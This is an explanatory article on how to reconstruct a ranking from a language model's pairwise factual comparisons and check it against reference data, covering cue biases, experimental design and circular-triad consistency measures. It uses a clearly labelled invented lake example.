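# Reconstructing a Ranking from a Language Model's Pairwise Factual Comparisons and Checking It Against the Facts

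## What a model's pairwise answers can be checked against

A pairwise factual comparison asks which of two things has more, or less, of some measurable property, as in "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" Here the rivers are the entities, length is the attribute, and a language model's choice between the two rivers is a pairwise answer. Researchers ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, such questions partly because each answer can be checked against a reference such as an atlas, and partly because a large set of answers allows tests that a single answer does not.

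If a model picks the Nile as longer than the Danube and the Danube as longer than the Rhine, it should also pick the Nile over the Rhine, because lengths can be put in order. This property is called transitivity, and it means that whenever A comes above B and B above C, A comes above C. If a model makes a choice in every pair and all its choices are transitive, a single ranking reproduces them all. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) starts from this standard result. Finding the ranking requires no statistics. The entity with the most wins must have beaten all the others, since by transitivity anything that beat it would also have beaten everything it beat, and so would have more wins. That entity goes at the top, and repeating the step with the remaining entities gives the rest of the ranking.

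Random answers are rarely transitive. Six entities make 15 pairs, and with two possible answers per pair there are 32,768 possible sets of answers, of which only 720 match an ordering of the six. A model answering by coin toss would produce one of those about 2% of the time. With ten entities, it would do so about once in ten million tries. Transitive or nearly transitive answers are therefore a sign that something systematic produced them. That may be knowledge of the rivers, but the answers alone are not enough to tell.

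### Three orderings of the same entities

A model's pairwise answers rarely all fit a single ordering, so researchers usually compute the ordering that fits them best, called the fitted ranking. One way to do this is with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength score. The true ordering sorts the same entities by their values in a reference source, such as a census. To get the recalled ordering, the experimenter asks the language model about one entity at a time ("How long is the Danube?") and sorts the entities by the numbers it gives, called the recalled values.

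The distance between the recalled ordering and the true one measures the model's knowledge, meaning whether the numbers it recalls are roughly right. Comparing the fitted ranking with the recalled ordering measures how the model uses that knowledge, meaning whether its choices between entities are consistent with those numbers. Comparing the fitted ranking with the true ordering measures overall correctness.

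Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, measured all of these, pair by pair, for ten attributes, from river length to the heat of chilli peppers. They tested ten open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Their "numerical accuracy" is the share of pairs that the model's recalled values put in the true order. Internal agreement, which they call "internal consistency", is the share of pairwise answers that match the order of the recalled values. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairwise answers that match the truth.

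Pairwise accuracy cannot replace the other two measures because it combines the accuracy of a model's numerical estimates with how closely its pairwise answers match them. A model with poor estimates and matching answers can score the same as one with good estimates and answers that don't match, though the two would need different remedies. The second problem is common, and Lehmann and colleagues found pairwise answers that contradicted the model's own estimates when those estimates would have given the right answer.

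A recalled value is a reply to a question, not a reading of whatever the model has stored, and the same model may give a different figure in another setting. Wolfram and Schein's 2025 workshop paper, *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, reported that OpenAI's gpt-4o repeated its mistakes across phrasings and languages, but often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts drew on the same underlying information. "How long is the Danube?" and "Which is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" are substantially different prompts in this sense. An experimenter therefore has to collect both recalled values and comparisons, and cannot infer one from the other.

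### The recall-and-compare hypothesis

The obvious explanation of how a model answers a comparison, called the recall-and-compare hypothesis, is that it retrieves both values internally, compares them, and names the entity with the larger one. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a possible mechanism for questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo is older than Lionel Messi, where the model would recall both birth years, compare them, and answer accordingly. The hypothesis concerns answers that the model gives immediately. A model that writes out both numbers before comparing them raises different questions.

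Let r(X) be the value the model retrieves for entity X. The hypothesis is that the model picks X over Y as having more of the attribute exactly when r(X) > r(Y). Several predictions follow, and confirming some of them would establish much more than confirming others.

If a model answers by retrieving a number r(X) for each entity and comparing the numbers, its answers should contain few contradictions. If r(X) is the same every time X comes up, there should be none, since r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C). If retrieval is a little noisy, some contradictions will appear, mostly among entities with nearly equal values. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare the populations of every pair of 50 US cities and the half-lives of every pair of 50 isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and task, they found more inconsistency than independent noise around one ordering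 could produce. Some of the inconsistency was concentrated on particular items. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, seemed to switch between several orderings of the cities. Denver came third, nearly level with New York, in two of them and 41st in the one with the most weight. These results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which each entity has one fixed number. They count less against a version in which the model's figure for a few cities changes from one question to the next, though nobody has shown that this happened with Denver.

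The most distinctive prediction of recall-and-compare is that the model's mistakes will follow its recalled values. If it recalls a greater length for the shorter of two rivers, it should pick that river as the longer one. Agreement with wrong values is much harder to explain in another way than agreement with correct ones, which proves little because any method that tends to find the right answer would produce it.

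If a model recalls two values and compares them, its errors should also fall mostly between close values. For example, if every recalled value is within 10% of the truth, the comparison can come out backwards only when the larger true value is less than 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times the smaller. But other procedures can produce the same pattern. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave models both quantities in the question, as in "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", so the models had nothing to recall. Accuracy still fell sharply as the quantities got closer, as it would if the models were comparing slightly imprecise magnitudes. Among pairs where one quantity was less than about 1.6 times the other, however, the true margin explained only 2% of the variation in one model's preferences, while two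 crude cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, explained 76%. These cues tend to favor opposite answers when the quantities are nearly equal, which is where the errors are concentrated.

El-Shangiti and colleagues fitted a regression to estimate a person's birth year from a model's internal activations as it processed a comparison question. The estimates were good (an R² above 0.8, where 1 is perfect). They then pushed the activations for the second person's name along the regression's main direction. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this changed the answer more often than a push in a random direction did. The difference was small for latitude, where the model they tested did little better than guessing. The experiment makes it hard to argue that numerical information plays no part in these answers. But the measure counts any changed answer, whether or not a later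 or earlier birth year would call for that change, so it does not show that the model compares two retrieved values.

### Fame, position and other cues

The main rival explanation to recall-and-compare is that the model follows a cue that has nothing to do with the attribute. The cue with the longest history is fame. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer reported asking about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has the larger population. Roughly two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans answered correctly. About half of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, and Goldstein and Gigerenzer proposed that people who recognise only one of two cities infer that it is the larger one. They called this the recognition heuristic and stressed that it works only where recognition correlates with the quantity in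 question.

Their rule is all-or-none, since it depends only on whether a person has heard of a city. A language model's training text mentions nearly every well-known place many times, so the natural counterpart is a graded rule, under which the model would choose whichever entity that text mentions more often. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, use France and Brazil to show how this rule can give the wrong answer. Brazil has some fifteen times the area, but France has about three times as many mentions in the text they counted. Across 215 countries and territories, though, mentions and area correlate fairly well (0.62 on logarithmic scales), so the rule would often be right.

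Fame is hard to rule out as a rival explanation because choosing by fame is perfectly transitive. Let m(X) be the number of times X appears in the training text, and suppose the model picks X over Y whenever m(X) > m(Y). If m(A) > m(B) and m(B) > m(C), then m(A) > m(C), so the model's answers cannot contradict each other. The same argument applies to recalled values, because any rule that assigns one number to each entity and picks the larger gives a consistent ranking, whatever the number represents.

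Models seem to carry a fame scale of roughly this kind. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two open models which of two entities is more popular, for 400 entities in each of five categories, and turned the answers into scores. The average rank correlation between these scores and how often the entities appeared in the models' training text was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger. Because the study asked about popularity directly, it does not show that a model ranks rivers by fame when asked about their length.

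*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a procedure that shuffles the candidates at random and then answers every comparison according to the shuffled order. It never produces a circular triad (three entities that beat one another in a ring), even though it uses no information about the candidates. Consistency is therefore evidence that some single scale lies behind the answers, but not that the scale matches the facts.

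A model may also tend to choose the entity that the question names first, or the one it names last. This can look like knowledge. If the experimenter works down a list and always names the higher entry first, a model that always chooses the first-named entity will reproduce the list's order exactly, and it will score 100% if the list runs from the longest river to the shortest. Asking each question again with the names swapped reveals this bias, but not a preference for the more famous entity, because swapping the names doesn't change how famous the entities are.

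Lehmann and colleagues examined fame, position and a third cue, the closeness of an entity's name to words such as "longest" in ordinary text. The most famous mountain is also the highest, so a model could pick it because of either fame or knowledge. They therefore built a subset of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. In this subset, a model was 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the right entity was also the more famous one. Position mattered more, with a ratio of almost 2 for one small model. Having the right numbers also mattered, and the ratio rose with model size to about 1.5 in the largest models. Since both recall and cues affected the answers, it seems sensible to ask how often a given model relies on each, and on which pairs.

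Chan and colleagues found something similar by following models through training. Early on, the number of mentions best predicted a model's choices. Position then became the best predictor, followed in some models by the true values. On country area, only the two largest of four sizes of the open model OLMo-2, with 13 and 32 billion parameters, reached this last phase. Chan and colleagues describe it as the correct algorithm, but their regression shows only that the choices came to follow the true values. A test of recall needs the values that the models themselves would give, which the regression did not include.

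### Six invented lakes

A small example makes the difference visible. The lakes below do not exist, and the figures and the model's answers are invented.

| Lake | True area (km²) | Recalled area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 880 |
| B | 700 | 720 |
| C | 600 | 610 |
| D | 350 | 300 |
| E | 320 | 340 |
| F | 100 | 90 |

The true ordering is A, B, C, D, E, F. The recalled ordering is the same except that E comes before D. Asked which lake is larger in each of the 15 pairs, the model answers 13 correctly but puts C above A and E above D.

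Both answers count equally as errors when checked against the true areas, but only the first agrees with the areas the model recalls. The model puts E above D, and it recalls an area of 340 for E and 300 for D, so recalling the two areas and comparing them would produce this error. The true areas are also close, so a modest recall error was enough to reverse their order. The model also puts C above A, even though it recalls 610 for C and 880 for A, and the two lakes are not close in either true or recalled area. Comparing those recalled areas could not have produced this answer. The model may have chosen C because it is more famous or was named first, or it may have retrieved a different area for one of the lakes when the question named both.

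## Choosing the entities and asking the comparison questions

The model in the lake example may have put C above A because the question named C first. If every question about those two lakes named C first, nobody can check this afterwards. Much of what pairwise answers can show depends on decisions the experimenter makes before asking any questions, starting with which attribute to compare.

### Choosing the attribute

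If the question and the reference source define the attribute differently, the experimenter will count errors that the model did not make. For example, in the United Nations' 2018 ranking of the world's largest cities by population, Tokyo came first and Jakarta 33rd. In the next edition, published in November 2025, Jakarta came first with nearly 42 million people, according to Axios' *This "megacity" has overtaken Tokyo to become the world's largest city* (2025). At least part of Jakarta's rise came from a new definition. Earlier editions used each country's own definition of a city's boundaries, while the new one applies the same population and density thresholds everywhere, according to ArchDaily's *Jakarta Becomes the World’s Most Populous City, According to New UN Data*.

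Moving Jakarta from 33rd place to first reverses the right answer in 32 pairs. A model that has learned the older ranking will get all 32 wrong when checked against the new one, and this will look like a gap in its knowledge of Jakarta. The errors won't look like near-ties either, since Destatis, Germany's statistical office, lists Jakarta at 41.9 million people and Tokyo at 33.4 million.

Human height has the same problem on a smaller scale, because shoes add two or three centimetres. If a source lists one basketball player at 201 cm in shoes and another at 200 cm barefoot, the second is probably taller, but a model that picks him will be marked wrong.

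Definitions can also differ within one experiment. When Lehmann and colleagues asked models for a city's population, they specified that the figure should include the metropolitan area, but in their comparison questions they asked only which city had the larger population. If a model gave metropolitan figures but compared the cities proper, its answers would seem inconsistent. It is safest to use the same definition, and where necessary the same year, in both kinds of question.

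The date matters less when the attribute is stable. Chawla and colleagues took isotope half-lives, which hardly change, from a database of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Social media followings change daily. Among the ten attributes that Lehmann and colleagues tested, every model's recalled values were furthest from the reference for followings and closest for atomic numbers.

Ties are a smaller problem. If a source lists two people at 183 cm, they have no correct order, so the experimenter should leave that pair out of the accuracy score but can still use it to test consistency. Attributes with finely graded values, such as population, produce few ties.

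### Choosing entities and pairs

The experimenter can weaken the link between fame and value by sorting candidate entities into bands by value and taking equal numbers of famous and obscure ones from each band. With two famous and two obscure entities in each of five bands, there are 20 entities and 190 pairs, of which 160 compare entities from different bands. The larger entity is the famous one in 40 of those 160 pairs and the obscure one in another 40, while in the remaining 80 the two are about equally well known. A model that always picks the more famous entity will be right on half of the 80 pairs that differ in fame, which is no better than guessing.

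Lehmann and colleagues instead built their balanced subset afterwards. They sorted the questions into 16 groups, according to whether each of the three cues and the model's own numbers were right or wrong, and kept as many from each group as the smallest one contained. This suits a large sample of pairs, but it works much less well for a round robin, which compares every pair in the set, because discarding pairs also breaks up the triads in which contradictions appear.

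Sets that commonly appear as ranked lists, such as the ten highest mountains, are also worth avoiding. A model could have learned the order directly and would then answer correctly without recalling any heights.

The pairs should cover both small and large value gaps, since errors on close values suggest different causes from errors on distant ones. Close pairs are a minority in most sets. For example, if each of 20 entities is 1.2 times as large as the next, the largest is about 32 times the smallest, and only 37 of the 190 pairs differ by a factor of less than 1.5. Lehmann and colleagues sampled pairs by splitting each set at the middle value and giving every entity one random partner from each half. This guarantees some variety but leaves near-ties to chance, so an experimenter interested in near-ties should sample extra ones.

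### Counting the cost

A round robin compares every entity with every other, so n entities give n(n−1)/2 pairs. Using two orders, two polarities ("Which is larger?" and "Which is smaller?") and three wordings gives twelve questions per pair, the number that Lehmann and colleagues used.

| Entities | Pairs | Questions with both orders and polarities | Questions with three wordings as well |
|---|---|---|---|
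| 20 | 190 | 760 | 2,280 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 19,800 | 59,400 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,998,000 | 5,994,000 |

Answers of a word or two take little compute, so comparing every pair among 20 or even 100 entities is usually practical. Chawla and colleagues chose 50 entities, which make 1,225 pairs. They asked about each pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly.

Asking about every pair in a set of 1,000 entities, at 12 questions per pair, would take about six million questions, which is hard to justify. For their largest sets, which were about this size, Lehmann and colleagues asked 24,000 questions covering roughly 2,000 pairs. That sample is large enough to measure accuracy but nearly useless for testing transitivity, because 1,000 entities form about 166 million triads, and 2,000 pairs drawn at random would include all three pairs for only about 11 of them.

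Many small round robins are a good compromise. Splitting 1,000 entities into 50 groups of 20 takes 9,500 pairs and completes 57,000 triads, whereas 9,500 random pairs would complete about 1,100. A single ranking of all the entities also requires some comparisons between groups.

### Asking in both orders and both polarities

Swapping the two names shows how much an answer depends on position, provided that the experimenter also knows how often answers change without a swap. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used pairwise judgments to replicate political science studies, measured both. When 493 requests were repeated unchanged, the winner changed by chance in 1.4% of cases. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study the model tended to choose the second statement, while in the other it had almost no preference for either position.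 The share of changed answers therefore does not measure how strongly a model prefers one position.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models compare texts that people had already graded, and found position bias mostly on pairs with similar grades. If the same is true of factual comparisons, a model that falls back on position when values are close will make errors on those pairs, just as a model that recalls and compares the values would. Asking each question in both orders helps to distinguish the two. If a model errs because it compares fixed but slightly wrong values, it gives the same wrong answer in both orders, whereas a model that goes by position gets one order right and the other wrong. Noisy recall can also change the answer between orders, but it shouldn't favor either position.

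Polarity also affects accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues found that models tended to do worse when the question asked for the smaller entity, although the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B, one of the largest they tested. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment by Shafiei and colleagues in which words such as "more" and "less" biased models' answers to equivalent math problems towards the word in the question.

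Reversing a question's polarity, for example by asking which river is shorter instead of which is longer, can reveal some uses of fame that swapping the order of the names cannot. A model that always picks the more famous river will name the same river as both the longer and the shorter. But a model that treats fame as a sign of length will pick the more obscure river as the shorter one, so its answers will be consistent and the test will miss its use of fame.

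The experimenter turns the answer to each of the four questions about a pair into a statement about which entity has more. For instance, picking Y as the smaller puts X above Y. The win probability of X over Y is the chance that an answer puts X above Y, averaged over the four questions. The table gives this probability for four simple rules when X is both larger and more famous than Y.

| Rule the model follows | "Larger?", X first | "Larger?", Y first | "Smaller?", X first | "Smaller?", Y first | Win probability of X |
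|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the true values | X | X | Y | Y | 1 |
| Pick the first name | X | Y | X | Y | 0.5 |
| Pick the more famous name | X | X | X | X | 0.5 |
| Assume that the more famous is larger | X | X | Y | Y | 1 |

Only the choice of entities can deal with the last rule. The middle two both average 0.5, as would a model that guessed, so it is important to keep the four answers as well as their average. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, similarly labels a pair order-sensitive if the winner changes with the order or if either order produces a tie, and lists those pairs separately because averaging would hide them. It also treats the pair as the statistical unit, since counting the two orders as independent observations would double the apparent sample size.

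Averaging also makes a biased model look less certain than it is. Suppose that a model would pick X over Y 88% of the time if position had no effect, and that a strong bias towards the first name raises this to 99.8% when X comes first and lowers it to 12% when X comes second. The average is 56%, so X still wins, but narrowly. *OSCAR* (2026) demonstrates this effect mathematically and in real data. For Llama-4-Scout, a measure of how sharply the model distinguished good answers from bad was 54% as large with swapping and averaging as with a correction for position. Keeping the results for the two orders separate allows the same correction later, through a position term in the fitted model.

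### The fixed-list trap

Asking each question in only one order is most risky when that order follows a list, as happens when a program pairs each entry in a sorted file with every entry below it. If the file contains 20 rivers and the model always picks the first name, all 190 answers fit the file's order, with no circular triads. An alphabetical ranking should make the experimenter suspicious, but if the file runs from the longest river to the shortest, the same habit produces the correct ranking by length and can be mistaken for knowledge.

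Even a weak preference, such as picking the first name 60% of the time in every pair, will reproduce the list just as well if the experimenter asks each question often enough to establish the model's majority answer.

If a coin toss decides which river each question names first, the model that always picks the first river will in effect choose between the rivers at random, and about 95 of its 190 answers will be right. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so about 285 of the 1,140 triads will be circular. The perfect ranking disappears, although the model is the same. Asking every question in both orders is better still. The model then picks each river in a pair once, which reveals its rule, whereas its answers to the randomised questions look just like guesses.

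Some models answer by position. Chan and colleagues trained small models of 163 million parameters, and those that saw few or no worked comparisons in training developed a strong position bias. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, asked the much larger Qwen 2.5-72B which of two paragraphs of random English words was better, and swapping the paragraphs changed the winner in all 4,950 pairs.

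Weaker biases can also change a ranking. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked answers that models had scored against written criteria, once with a fixed presentation order and once with a balanced one. Even for the least biased model, the top answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Statistical correction cannot always remove the effect of presenting entities in a fixed order. *DIAL* (2026) gives the formal condition for separating an order effect from the entities' strengths: no set of strengths could produce the same effect across all the pairs asked. Comparing only neighbors on a list, with the higher one always first, violates this condition because equally spaced strengths would produce the same pattern. A full round robin in list order satisfies it, but this helps little if the model always picks the first name, because the higher entry then wins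 every comparison.

### Reading the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The experimenter can take the most probable token, which gives a greedy answer, or draw many answers at random according to the probabilities and count how often each entity wins. If the provider reveals the probabilities, the experimenter can read them directly.

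When the model answers immediately, repeated sampling only estimates probabilities that can be read directly. If the model is evenly split between two answers, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten samples and 5 with 100. When reading the probabilities, Chan and colleagues used the first token at which the two names differ, because names such as "New York" and "New Orleans" begin with the same word. Asking for a label such as "A" or "B" avoids this problem, but the model may be biased toward one label, so Chawla and colleagues assigned labels at random.

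Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how the method of reading a verdict from a model's output affects transitivity. Their models judged which of two replies to a prompt was better, with each pair shown in both orders. In one method, the researchers took the greedy answer for each order and recorded a tie if the two disagreed. In the other, they averaged the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner. The table gives the share of triplets that violated transitivity.

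| Model | Greedy answers, combined afterwards | Probabilities, averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, after written reasoning | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immediate answer | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after written reasoning | 23.4% | 4.0% |

Averaging the probabilities first removed more than four fifths of the violations for the smaller model, but these violations include more than circular triads. Wang and colleagues also count a violation when A beats B and B ties with C, but A only ties with C. The greedy method creates a tie whenever a swap changes the winner, while averaged probabilities hardly ever tie exactly. Some of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer ties. Anyone comparing the consistency of two models should at least read their answers the same way.

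The probabilities contain information that greedy answers leave out. In a version of the task that also allowed ties, averaging the probabilities from the two orders of the entities before choosing an answer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 56.7% to 73.1%. When the two orders gave opposite answers, the answer with the higher probability was often correct.

Written reasoning removes most of this information. On the same benchmark, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 for immediate answers and 0.002 after the model had explained itself. By then the explanation has usually determined the answer. A test of recall-and-compare concerns immediate answers, so it is better to ask for the name alone and read its probability. If the model compares two slightly noisy values, the probability should approach 0.5 as the values approach each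 other, and a single greedy answer cannot show that.

### Refusals, ties and unreadable answers

Some answers name both entities or neither. Lehmann and colleagues first checked whether exactly one of the two names appeared. If not, they looked for phrases that showed which entity the model meant, then for part of a name ("China" for "People's Republic of China"), and finally for near-matches in spelling. Depending on the model, an average of 0% to 5.5% of comparison answers remained unreadable, and the share reached 15.8% for one model on one attribute.

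Any rule for reading the model's choice from its answer has to treat the two entities alike. A rule that takes the first name in the answer can record a position bias that the model does not have, because the model may repeat the question before deciding, as in "Between the Danube and the Nile, the Nile is longer." The rule also should not use the true values. When a model gave several numbers for one entity, Lehmann and colleagues kept the one closest to the truth, which tends to make recalled values look more accurate than they are.

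They left unreadable answers out of their scores. This is harmless if such answers are equally common on easy and hard pairs, but a model may well refuse more often when it is unsure. Suppose it refuses 100 of 1,000 questions, all about nearly equal values, and answers 810 of the other 900 correctly. Leaving out the refusals gives a score of 90%. Counting each refusal as half right, the expected result of guessing, gives 86%. Both figures are worth reporting, along with the number of refusals for each size of gap between the values.

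Li filled the rare gaps in the data with random choices, while Wang and colleagues recorded a tie. Both methods give each entity half credit on average, but random choices can create circular triads that the model never produced, so recording a tie is safer. Chawla and colleagues instructed their models to choose, and allowed for arbitrary choices in the analysis by assuming that the model chooses at random with probability α. X then beats Y with probability α/2 + (1−α)p, where p is the probability that the ranking implies. If α is 0.2, X has at most a 90% chance of beating Y, even when p is 1.

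Offering "about equal" as an answer would reduce refusals, but the model could then choose it for close pairs, where a forced choice can reveal a slight preference.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Li's paper is mainly about how to estimate a model's error rate when there is no reference to check against, a problem that factual comparisons do not have. Li asked six models which of two texts was better, using 100 texts of each of five kinds, from short poems to paragraphs of invented words, and inferred the error rate from inconsistencies in the answers.

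Li's method assumes that the texts have a true order and that the model errs with the same probability ε on every question. When the model compares a pair in both orders, both answers are right with probability (1−ε)² and both wrong with probability ε². They disagree with probability 2ε(1−ε), and the pair then counts as a tie. Each text's score is its wins minus its losses. Without errors, the scores of 100 texts would run 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Errors make this spacing uneven, so Li simulated sets of answers for many values of ε and chose the value that made the spacing as uneven as it was in the model's scores.

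To measure position bias, Li split the error rate into ε₊, for pairs where the better text comes first, and ε₋, for pairs where it comes second. The two rates cannot be separated if the scores use equal numbers of answers from each order. Li therefore asked each question three times in each order and averaged estimates from different combinations of the answers, some with more answers from one order than the other.

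When ChatGPT (the GPT-4.1 mini version) compared short poems, 39% of pairs changed winner when the order of the two poems was swapped. Li's estimate of ε was 13.0%, with 15.5% for ε₊ and 10.0% for ε₋, which suggests a slight lean towards the second poem. Estimates of ε for the other models ranged from 2.5% for Qwen to 16.5% for Gemini. Each of three changes to the prompt, such as translating it into Chinese, moved the estimate of ε by more than a third on average.

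Li's figures for ChatGPT do not fit the method's assumptions. If ε were 13%, then 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of pairs should change winner, far fewer than the observed 39%. Explaining 39% would take an error rate of about 26.5%. The most likely reason is that errors are more common between texts of similar quality. If a text ties with its five nearest neighbors above and its five nearest below, for instance, the missing losses and wins cancel, and its score does not change. The method therefore misses many of the errors between close neighbors.

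The method can also miss position bias because it only considers error rates up to 50%. A model that always picks the first text has an ε₊ of 0% and an ε₋ of 100%, so its ε₋ is outside that range. For Qwen on the random-word paragraphs, every answer depended on position, but the method estimated rates of 40.5% and 40.0%, which would indicate almost no position bias.

Because the true values are known, the experimenter can measure both error rates directly by counting errors separately for questions that name the larger entity first and questions that name it second. The model that always picks the first entity would have error rates of 0% and 100%. The true values also reveal consistent errors. Li's method would estimate an error rate of zero for a model that ranks rivers strictly by fame, however many of its answers were wrong.

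## Counting contradictions among the answers

Counting contradictions can test whether the answers follow a single scale, as recall-and-compare requires. It cannot measure accuracy, because a model that ranks items strictly by fame never contradicts itself, even when its answers are wrong.

### Circular triads and the coefficient of consistency

The answers form a directed graph in which each entity is a point and each pairwise answer is an arrow from the winner to the loser. When every pair has been compared, exactly one arrow connects every two points, and the graph is called a tournament. If the experimenter asked about a pair several times, the average answer determines the arrow's direction. An exactly tied pair gets no arrow, and the triads that contain it are not counted.

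Each entity's number of wins is enough to count the circular triads. In a transitive triad, exactly one entity beats the other two, while in a circular triad each entity beats one. An entity with s wins is therefore at the top of s(s−1)/2 transitive triads, one for every pair of entities it has beaten. Subtracting these from the number of all triads leaves the circular ones:

T = C(n,3) − Σ C(sᵢ,2)

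Here n is the number of entities and sᵢ is the number of comparisons entity i wins. The number of triads is C(n,3) = n(n−1)(n−2)/6, and C(s,2) = s(s−1)/2.

There is no need to count longer loops separately, because in a full round robin every loop contains a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer loop to a circular triad, so if T is zero, there are no loops and all the answers fit one ordering.

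T is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. With an odd number of entities, each can win half its comparisons, and the formula gives a maximum of n(n²−1)/24. With an even number, half the entities win one more comparison than the other half, and the maximum is n(n²−4)/24. In 1940, the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith used this maximum, T_max, to define the coefficient of consistency, ζ = 1 − T/T_max. ζ is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible.

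In the example of the six invented lakes, the model put C above A and E above D and answered the other 13 questions correctly. Lakes A, B and C have four wins each, D has one, E has two and F has none. The sum of C(sᵢ,2) is 6 + 6 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 19, and there are 20 triads, so T is 20 − 19 = 1. The circular triad is A, B and C. The maximum T for six lakes is 6 × 32/24 = 8, so ζ is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

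The lake model's ζ of 0.875 is less impressive than it looks, because random answers also score well above zero on small sets. On average, they make one triad in four circular, which is well below the maximum when there are few entities. Their expected ζ is 3/(n+1) for odd n and 3/(n+2) for even n, or 0.375 for six entities, 0.14 for 20 and 0.06 for 50. Of the 32,768 possible sets of answers about six lakes, 1,680 contain at most one circular triad, so random answers would match or beat the lake model's score about 5% of the time. With 20 entities, a ζ of 0.875 would mean about 41 circular triads. Random answers would average 285, with a standard deviation of about 15, so chance could not explain the result.

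When the experimenter has asked about only some of the pairs, the share of circular triads among the complete ones can stand in for the share among all. Pokharel and colleagues give the estimator as

ζ̂ = 1 − (T_obs/N_obs) × C(n,3)/T_max

where N_obs is the number of triads with all three answers and T_obs is the number of these that are circular. In their simulations with 30 entities and a true ζ of about 0.86, the estimates averaged close to the true value even when only 20% of the pairs were available. Single estimates vary a good deal, though, because 20% of the pairs complete only about 32 of the 4,060 triads.

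The estimator assumes that the choice of pairs is independent of their difficulty. Adding extra near-ties to study small value gaps would make ζ̂ too low, and refusals on near-ties would probably make it too high. It is safer to compute ζ̂ from the randomly chosen pairs alone. Many small round robins also work if entities are assigned to groups at random.

### Errors that create no contradiction

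If X ranks d places above Y in a transitive set of answers, reversing the answer for that pair creates d − 1 circular triads. Each of the d − 1 entities ranked between them loses to X and beats Y, and Y now beats X, so the three form a circular triad. An entity ranked above both still beats both, and an entity ranked below both still loses to both, so neither forms a circular triad with X and Y.

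Lakes A and C are two ranks apart, so reversing their order creates one circular triad. Reversing D and E creates none because they are neighbors in the ranking. In this example, ζ reflects the error on A and C, which the model's recalled areas cannot explain, but not the error on D and E, which they can.

Even frequent errors between neighbors lower ζ only slightly. Suppose a model picks at random between the two answers for each of the 19 neighboring pairs among 20 entities and gets all the remaining pairs right. A circular triad appears only where three consecutive entities have both neighboring pairs wrong, which has a one-in-four chance in each of the 18 such runs. On average, the model gives nine or ten wrong answers but produces only 4.5 circular triads, for a ζ of about 0.986.

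A wrong value creates no contradictions if the model uses it in every comparison. If a model answered from the true areas but used 800 km² for F, the smallest lake, it would wrongly put F above B, C, D and E. Four of its 15 answers would be wrong, but all 15 would fit the ordering A, F, B, C, D, E, so ζ would be 1. If it used 800 km² only when comparing F with B, it would make one error and produce three circular triads. Wolfram and Schein found mistakes in gpt-4o that persisted across phrasings and languages, and these could also leave ζ unchanged.

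### Reversals, groups and the cyclic part

T depends on both the number of odd answers and how many ranks they span, because a reversal across many ranks creates many circular triads. The minimum number of reversals is the smallest number of answers that would have to change for all of them to fit one ordering, regardless of how many ranks they span. For the six lakes it is one. Changing the answer about A and C is enough, since the ordering can put E above D.

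Finding this minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set. Integer programming can find the exact minimum for sets of moderate size. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses it this way on models' comparisons of competing texts.

Strongly connected groups show how far the contradictions extend. In such a group, a chain of arrows leads from every member to every other. Lakes A, B and C form one group, and D, E and F each form a group of their own. In a full round robin, every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one, so the groups can be ranked consistently and contradictions occur only within them.

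The table compares these measures for four patterns of answers about 20 entities.

| Pattern | Circular triads | ζ | Minimum reversals | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers follow fame | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One reversal, first against last | 18 | 0.945 | 1 | 20 |
| One reversal, seven ranks apart | 6 | 0.982 | 1 | 8 |
| Six reversals in separate trios, each two ranks apart | 6 | 0.982 | 6 | 3 |

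The last two patterns have the same ζ, but one contains a single odd answer and the other has small errors along most of the scale. In the second pattern, one odd answer ties all 20 entities into one group, so a large group does not by itself mean a ranking is hopeless.

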